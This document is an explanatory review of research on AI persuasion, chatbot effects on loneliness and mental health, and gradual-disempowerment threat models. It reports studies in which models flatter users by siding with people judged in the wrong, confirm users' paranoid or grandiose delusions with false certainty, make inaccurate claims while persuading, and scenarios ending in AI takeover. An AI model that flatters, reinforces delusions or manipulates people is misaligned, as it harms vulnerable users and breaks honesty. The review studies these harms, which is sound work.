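*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated a political statement, talked with a model instructed to change their view of it, and rated it again. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information they were given about the person.

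Tailoring messages to the person made little difference. Models given people's earlier opinions, and sometimes personal details such as age and party, were only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will find and exploit each voter's psychological weak spots.

In the British experiments, letting people reply to the AI made a bigger difference. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for either interaction or tailoring over a generic message. The two teams agree that tailoring adds little but differ on interaction. The British result is hard to dismiss because the sample was so large, though the advantage may depend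 on the model and the kind of conversation.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also built a cheap persuasion tool by training a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. A chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies for each turn, and the tool sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older GPT-4o, so someone who wants to persuade people doesn't need access to the largest models.

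The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values did less well. Across the experiments, shifts also tended to be larger in conditions where the models made more checkable claims.

Overall, 81 per cent of those claims were accurate, but the instruction to use facts cut the accuracy of the newer GPT-4o from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26. About 30 per cent of that combination's claims were inaccurate.

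The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this research and the voter experiments, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that has to keep making factual claims may run out of true ones. That is still a problem for its audience, who take in the false claims along with the true ones.

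### Chatbots against expert persuaders

These experiments compared chatbots with silence or leaflets, but campaigns can also employ people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

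| Persuader | Preparation | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, after coaching | A further eight hours with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
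| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

Of the people who initially opposed a policy position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on which positions everyone would argue for and could earn cash prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let the debaters talk to the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results.

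The AI's main advantage was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The models therefore appear to do what debaters already do, but much faster, rather than draw on knowledge of human psychology that debaters lack.

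This makes it harder to say whether the influence counts as manipulation. Giving someone evidence is usually the clearest example of informing their judgement. But 37 claims in a quarter of an hour are more than most people can check, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments. They add that opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, but the AI's effects faded no faster than the human persuaders'.

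*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure manipulation separately, which persuasion experiments of this kind don't do. The researchers tested a model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Google DeepMind (2026), where most of the team works, explains that they measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well its attempts work. The two can differ, since a model could try often but rarely succeed, or the reverse. The researchers compare a group without AI with two groups whose AI steers them, explicitly in only one of the two, and they record what people do as well as what they think.

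### Donations and other actions

People can change an opinion in a survey without giving anything up, so the last of the 2026 experiments used money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants each talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, or to an AI about an unrelated subject. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

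Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The AI's lead of nearly 15 pence is well supported, but the three-to-one ratio is less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 12 pence. The canvassers were also typing to strangers and might have done better in person. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

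The money was real, but it was a small sum that participants had only just received. Giving it away is a much smaller step than setting up a monthly payment or changing a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other recent experiments in which AI led people to buy products and sign petitions, so the effect on behaviour isn't confined to one charity. But in some of this work, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act politically, and effects on attitudes did not predict effects on actions, so a chatbot that is good at changing minds may not be equally good at changing behaviour.

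### Persuasion for good

The same abilities can correct mistakes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the follow-up came after two months. The result is striking because people often hold such beliefs despite the evidence. But Costello and colleagues reported in a 2026 preprint that language models can also convince people to believe in conspiracies. The benefit therefore depends on what people tell the model to argue.

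How persuasive a model is also depends on who people think is behind it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, using arguments that most academic economists would accept. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Such distrust would help people resist propaganda, but it would also make their misconceptions harder to correct.

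AI can also improve political conversations without trying to change anyone's mind. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. If Harari is right that democracy is a conversation, AI that improves conversations is as relevant to his argument as AI that persuades people.

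### From the experiment to society

All these conversations took place under conditions that are rare outside experiments. The researchers paid people to take part, exposed them to only one side's arguments, and usually measured the effect straight afterwards.

Most of the effect then wears off. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted people from their later political experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The remaining 1.9 points are much smaller than the figures that make headlines, but still remarkable for a single typed conversation of about 15 minutes. They also make it unlikely that participants had only been telling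 the researchers what they wanted to hear.

A simple sum shows how much depends on the number of people a campaign can reach:

average shift in the population = share of people reached × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose a campaign persuades a tenth of voters to have one conversation with a chatbot about a presidential candidate. If the conversation moves each of them by 3 points and a third of that shift remains after a month, average support rises by 0.1 × 3 × ⅓, or a tenth of a point. If the conversation is about a policy question instead, and the shift is 13 points with 40 per cent remaining, the rise is about half a point. That could decide a very close referendum, but it wouldn't transform what a society believes. If the other side reaches as many people with an equally good chatbot, the two effects may largely cancel out.

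Reaching a tenth of voters would itself be difficult. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, which suggests that many people find such conversations interesting once they start. But the participants had already agreed to take part in a survey, and people with no interest in politics may never start such a conversation.

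These points underlie the argument that fears of AI persuasion are exaggerated. Nyhan and colleagues make this argument in a 2026 preprint, *Easy to produce, hard to persuade*. People have limited attention and existing opinions, and AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. Ben Tappin, who worked on both sets of British experiments, argues in a 2025 preprint that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital mass persuasion. A mediocre message can have more effect than a brilliant one if far more people see it.

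The recent experiments weaken one part of this argument. For typed conversation, it is no longer reasonable to assume, as it was in 2023, that persuasion can have only a limited effect and that AI will do no better than a competent person. The sceptics have been right so far about tailored messages. The experiments provide very little evidence about whether AI can attract people's attention, because the researchers paid for participants' attention.

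Evidence from real elections is thinner. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, but these reports don't show that AI changed any result. Lin and colleagues worked during real campaigns, which makes their estimates more realistic, but they measured support for candidates, not who won. An effect of the size they found would also be very hard to detect in an election result, because the economy, the candidates and other campaigning change at the same time. The absence of an obvious AI-driven upset is therefore stronger evidence against enormous effects than against small ones.

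The argument about limited exposure is weakest for systems that people already choose to use. A campaign has to interrupt voters, but users of general chatbots start the conversation themselves, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which such conversations shifted political views even though nobody had told the chatbot to persuade. If a popular model leaned slightly to one side, its users would encounter that slant repeatedly, and most would have no opposing chatbot to balance it. The company that decides which positions the model argues for could then have more influence than any campaign using it.

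How much further repeated conversations would move people depends on whether the effects build up or keep fading between conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that to future research. In the calculation above, a popular chatbot could reach a very large share of people, but the shift per conversation would probably be much smaller than 13 points, since most people are asking for help with something else.

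## What do AI systems do to mental health, dependence and judgement?

The persuasion experiments mostly tested single conversations about politics, but many people talk to chatbots about their own lives. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. They mostly used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

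Randomised trials of this kind of use last a few weeks at most and measure fairly mild outcomes such as loneliness. The evidence about psychosis and suicide comes from usage data and individual cases, which are much weaker evidence that AI use is the cause.

### Loneliness

A conversation with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after either kind of conversation. It didn't change significantly after YouTube, and it rose by 5 points among people who did nothing. Each group had only about 40 to 60 people, but larger experiments in the same paper also found a drop.

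Loneliness fell by 8.7 points when the researchers told a chatbot to be caring and friendly, but by only 2.1 points when they told the same model to be formal and brief. Participants felt much more "heard" by the caring version, which seemed to explain most of its advantage.

However, the relief seems to wear off between conversations instead of building up. In another of these experiments, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week, and their loneliness fell by about 6 points during the average session. But over the week, it fell no faster than in a control group that only filled in a daily questionnaire.

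This may be why longer trials have found so little benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or on how people felt about their social lives, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. Participants who saw Replika as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with friends and family, but the measure did not distinguish good effects from bad, and the trial did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

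The review also describes a study in which texting with another person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. De Freitas and colleagues found no such advantage after 15 minutes. The benefits of human company may take longer to appear, since a stranger can become a friend.

In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

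In one trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation rather than a randomised finding. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away during the trial may become lonelier and use the chatbot more for the same reason. The average participant used it for only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for under 28, so the trial provides very little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

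The researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke, and what they talked about. The effects were small and mixed. People who spoke were less lonely than those who typed, by about 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent. People assigned personal topics became a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained use of companions to lower well-being, through reduced contact with other people. This explanation is plausible, but lower well-being could also lead people to use companions more. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that when someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both.

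### Attachment

In the strongest trial of attachment, Kirk and colleagues made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, from very cold to very warm. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. They asked 2,028 people to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people had only a single conversation.

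The warm versions were more engaging than the cold ones, but their advantage fell from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Attachment grew, however, as measured by how sad people were when conversations ended. They were sadder with the warm versions than with the cold ones, by about 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. Participants also felt less understood each week, and the decline was steeper with the warm versions.

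Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting, because people with an addiction can want something without liking it. Kirk and colleagues think they saw a mild form of this. Four weeks of conversations with AI had no discernible benefit for mental or social health, yet people exposed to warm versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. "Addiction" is too strong a word for these results. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and most people are a little sad when something pleasant ends.

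People also preferred moderately warm versions of the model to very warm ones, which gives companies that want to keep their users some reason to limit warmth. The typical leading model released in 2025 was already about a quarter of the way from the unaltered Llama to the warmest version. Giving the model access to a person's earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. That counts somewhat against Suleyman's account of memory, although his argument was mainly about trust and attachment, and four weeks may be too short to test it.

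### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy could also harm people who don't think of a chatbot as a friend. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what their users have done. Their test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

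The researchers then tested what such answers do to people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the two experiments that used imaginary disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who hadn't.

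In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that a machine had. Participants trusted the machine less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much under either label. In the live conversations, people rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery.

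These are substantial effects for a single conversation, but it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery. The comparison model's replies criticised what people had done, which may have lowered their confidence as much as endorsement raised it in the other group. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some participants in the live experiment may also have been in the right, which nobody outside the conflict could judge. The researchers asked people straight after the conversation what they intended to do, but didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

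### Users in distress

None of these trials could reveal much about severe illness. The most widely quoted figures on that subject come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025 the company estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment. The percentages look tiny until we turn them into numbers of people:

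| Sign in a given week | Share of users | With 800 million users | With 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The first total is close to the number of ChatGPT users when OpenAI made the estimates. The second is the total for September 2026, and the figures based on it use the same rates, which may have changed since. Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

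The true numbers could be quite different, because detecting something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 400 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 300 of them and wrongly flags one in every 2,500 other users will flag about 700 people, about 400 of them wrongly. The reported rate would be 0.07 per cent, while the true rate is 0.04 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges the problem but doesn't give its detector's error rates.

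Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users in crisis would not show that ChatGPT had harmed any of them. In any population of a billion people, many are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, whether or not they use a chatbot. Some of them will turn to one because they are already ill or because nobody else is awake. The chatbot may make some of these people worse and persuade others to call a helpline, and the count includes them all. To measure the harm, we would need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without the chatbot.

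The count does show that many vulnerable people talk to ChatGPT, so how it answers them matters. OpenAI tested its answers on more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, chosen because models were likely to handle them badly. An automated grader judged that the previous version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 27 per cent of them, and the new version in 92 per cent. In a similar test on suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77 to 91 per cent. OpenAI wrote the standards and graded its own models, and the clinicians who reviewed answers for it agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. But such a large improvement from one update suggests that many of the earlier failures were avoidable.

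### What the chatbot said

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases where the chatbot might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. The researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, used language models to rate the conversations, which protected users' privacy.

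About one conversation in 1,300 (0.08 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. The researchers found signs that such distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048 per cent of conversations. They found signs that users had acted against their own values, such as later regret, in 0.018 per cent.

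For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distortion and 48,000 in which a user had apparently adopted a distorted belief. We can't convert these counts into numbers of people, because someone in the middle of a delusional episode might have dozens of conversations in a week.

The rates are uncertain. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level severity scale, but an error of one level can rate a moderate case as severe. The count of actual harms is more likely to be too low than too high, since people who act on bad advice have little reason to return to the chatbot and report what happened.

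The average also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms. The share was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all conversations. A chatbot whose users talk more about their lives and less about code would therefore probably have a higher rate than Claude.

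Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found. Among rated conversations, worrying ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The models may have changed, or the people who chose to leave ratings may have.

### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Østergaard and colleagues that links long conversations with AI to delusional beliefs and real-world harm. Cheng and colleagues cite a New York Times report from June 2025 about people who spiralled after asking a chatbot questions. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis". Individual cases can alert doctors to a new problem, and the details of some are very persuasive, but they can't show how common the problem is or what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot.

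The Claude conversations provide better evidence of how a chatbot responds to users' false beliefs. In one group, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges, sometimes more, Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". When some users asked "am I crazy?", Claude rarely or inconsistently expressed doubt or suggested seeing a doctor. In another group, Claude similarly confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or gods. Most often, Claude agreed with a false belief the user already held rather than inventing one.

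There is direct evidence that a deployed chatbot has reinforced beliefs that look delusional. It is much harder to show that a chatbot has made a healthy person psychotic. Psychosis often develops gradually, and a person in its early stages may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because of the illness. A transcript may not show what the user believed before the conversation began.

Some families have sued AI companies. Kirk and colleagues refer to lawsuits after the deaths of young users, and say these concerns led to urgent changes in safeguards. Cheng and colleagues cite CNN's August 2025 coverage of a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide.

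Lawsuits are useful sources because they can make chat records public, but a complaint is one side's account. Even if both sides agree that a young person died after talking to a chatbot, the claims that the chatbot caused the death and that the company is legally responsible remain allegations unless a court finds them proved. A settlement doesn't prove them, and neither does a decision to let the case proceed, because at that stage an American judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true. A verdict against the company would concern only that person's death, and wouldn't show how many others had died for the same reason.

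### Skill and independent judgement

The loss of skill that the Scientific American essay predicts would be a slower harm, and people might not notice it in themselves. Some Claude users already seem to leave much of their romantic communication to Claude. They asked it to write messages word for word, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and it also told them which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

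People can lose some skills without being harmed. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a loss as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on their values. By that standard, it would matter if people could no longer tell a good argument from a bad one, but not if they forgot how to format a bibliography.

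Usage data cannot show that anyone has lost a skill. A person who asks Claude to write a difficult message may never have been good at writing them, or may still be good at it and want to save time. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also did not test whether people had become worse at solving problems by themselves. Emotional conversations increased reliance on the chatbot by about 9 points compared with political ones, but the trial measured reliance with questions about wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and using its advice.

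A proper test of whether AI weakens people's skills has to measure how they perform without it. Researchers could randomly assign people to do the same work with or without AI for several months, then compare how well both groups do it unaided. They would need to study beginners and experienced workers separately, because an experienced doctor may lose a skill, while a medical student may never acquire it. The experiments on sycophantic advice measured people's own judgement after a conversation, but they found a changed opinion about one dispute, which is less serious than a lasting decline in the ability to judge disputes.

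### Finding the cause

If chatbots were causing a lot of severe mental illness, psychiatric admissions or suicide rates might rise. The trials and usage studies described here did not measure either. National statistics are hard to interpret because they also change with the economy, access to treatment and the way hospitals record diagnoses. Chatbots have spread through many countries at about the same time, so there are few places without them to use as a comparison.

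Stable national figures for psychiatric admissions could make a very large effect from chatbots unlikely without ruling out a smaller one. If a country had 100,000 admissions a year and the total normally varied by about 3,000, another 1,000 caused by chatbots would not be noticeable in the total, although it would be a serious harm to those 1,000 people. An extra 20,000 would be obvious, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that had changed.

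Ordinary trials are too small to detect changes in outcomes as rare as psychosis. If one person in 1,000 had a psychotic episode during a study without using a chatbot, and using one raised that risk by half, researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They also can't ethically expose vulnerable people to a chatbot they expect to make them worse.

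AI companies are in a better position to run a study of the necessary size, because they regularly change models that hundreds of millions of people use. If a company expected a new version to handle crises better, it could release that version first to a random half of its users. With the users' consent, independent researchers could then compare the two groups' hospital records. Nobody would receive a worse model than they already had. If the group with the new version had fewer admissions or suicide attempts, the change in the model would very probably be the reason.

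That study would test whether a chatbot's behaviour affects severe outcomes, but not whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one. To test that, researchers would need to pay a random group of regular users to stop for a while, much as people deactivated Facebook in the earlier experiments. People with paranoid beliefs may be the least willing to share their medical records, so both designs could miss some of the most important cases.

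Either study would also have to look beyond the average effect. Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide harm to a group of people, and that a poorly designed search through subgroups can produce unreliable findings. To avoid both problems, the researchers should decide before seeing any results which users they expect to be at greatest risk, such as people with a history of psychosis, and recruit enough of them to study separately.

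## Could gradual effects add up to a catastrophe?

Most of the effects that researchers have measured so far are modest, and many fade. They could still contribute to a catastrophe if they built up over time or combined with other damage faster than people could repair it. An accumulative risk like this builds up through many smaller, interacting harms instead of one decisive event. Three papers from 2024 and 2025 describe how AI might create such a risk. All three are about existential catastrophe, a more demanding standard than very large harm, and treat influence over people as one cause among several.

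### A weakened society and a trigger

People usually picture existential risk from AI as a superintelligent system doing something sudden and disastrous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a gradual path, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, until some event triggers a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, which results from the total of many emissions that each matter little.

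Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The story runs roughly as follows:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make reasoned public debate almost impossible.
2. Automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent come to own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
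3. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
4. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people protest and riot.
5. Years of disinformation have left people distrustful and divided, which makes it harder to restore order.
6. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The cyberattack starts this society's collapse. Propaganda weakens the society beforehand and slows its recovery afterwards, while unemployment and inequality add to the unrest. Even without the propaganda, the power would still go off on three continents. The world of 2040 would be distrustful, heavily watched and very unequal if the cyberattack never happened, but it would not have collapsed.

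The story is least convincing at the end, where the collapse becomes permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more connected. Her example is Covid-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of what it disrupted later recovered.

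Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as an illustration and leaves computer simulations of it to future work. She sees no inherent reason to think the gradual route is less plausible than the sudden one. She may be right, but showing that each step could happen doesn't establish how likely the whole sequence is.

### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a catastrophe could happen without anything collapsing. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But they think the more important, less visible reason is that these systems can't work without human labour and thought. If AI replaced both, that reason would disappear.

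The economic part of the argument is the clearest. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI did the same work better or more cheaply, firms that kept employing people would lose business to firms that didn't. Wages would shrink, and the economy would respond less and less to what ordinary people wanted.

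Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices, and those people can refuse orders or rebel. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police and soldiers, might have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

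AI could influence behaviour mainly through culture. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without people. They could also test huge numbers of messages to find the ones that best exploit people's biases, and take over the roles of friends, advisers and partners. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this could happen faster than societies develop "antibodies", meaning the kind of wariness people have slowly learned towards spam and social media addiction.

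Their real example of a machine-friendly cultural pattern is fairly harmless. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote about it online, those accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture to correct a bad state, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and uses the money to support everyone who has lost their job. These people can afford to live, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

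This argument depends much more on AI replacing people than on AI persuading them. People could lose their wages and bargaining power to AI even if chatbots never changed anyone's mind. But if chatbots couldn't do people's jobs, governments would still need taxpayers and soldiers, and even extremely persuasive chatbots would matter mainly because they might stop those people from using the power they had.

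The full argument also depends on AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people, at a competitive price. It therefore gives little support to the claim that AI will endanger civilisation long before it matches human abilities. Humanity's influence is also hard to define. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a single estimate of it does not specify which people hold it or which decisions they can still contest.

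### Harms that make other harms worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact and so do more damage together than they would separately. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) rests on three claims: AI will cause several different harms, these will make one another much worse, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single power dominates the world at the start, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that nobody builds an AI agent with unlimited ambitions. These assumptions make his scenario closer to the concerns of Harris and Harari than one in which AI does nearly all the work.

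Bales's list of harms includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. His most useful idea is that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with any problem, including the other harms. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals.
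- Rich people protect themselves from the damage and feel little need to fix it.
- Disinformation and rapid change leave people unable to agree about what is wrong.

Only the last of these is about influence over beliefs. It is close to Harris's idea of human downgrading.

From there, Bales sees three possible routes to existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand over most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests. A weakened society could also fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have resisted. Disinformation makes each route harder to prevent, but the main causes are unequal access to AI, automated armies and competitive pressure.

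Bales does not argue that any of this is likely. He compares his method to NASA's search for ways a space mission could fail, and he deliberately leaves out effects that might help. For instance, AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, or a frightening accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. This is a sensible way to search for dangers, but the probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on the effects he leaves out.

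Even if each of the three claims is plausible, it may be unlikely that all of them are true. If each had an even chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. A one-in-eight risk of existential catastrophe would be alarming, but nobody has a sound basis for choosing those numbers.

Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he judged AI-written text to be about as persuasive as text written by people. In later experiments, conversational AI was more persuasive than expert debaters. These results make serious harm from disinformation more plausible, but they aren't evidence that the harms will multiply one another or end in catastrophe.

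### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out too much of how societies behave. He objects mainly to the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which he says every feedback loop makes things worse. In his view, both treat the public as onlookers while technology leads society to disaster, although people have often fought the effects of new machines. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking American screenwriters demanded protection from AI.

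He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, welfare systems and relations between government and business, so AI is likely to spread through them at different speeds and with different results. That counts against the "global and permanent" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Jedlička argues that predictions can change what happens. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A prediction of disempowerment could have the opposite effect, because people who believe it may act to prevent it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

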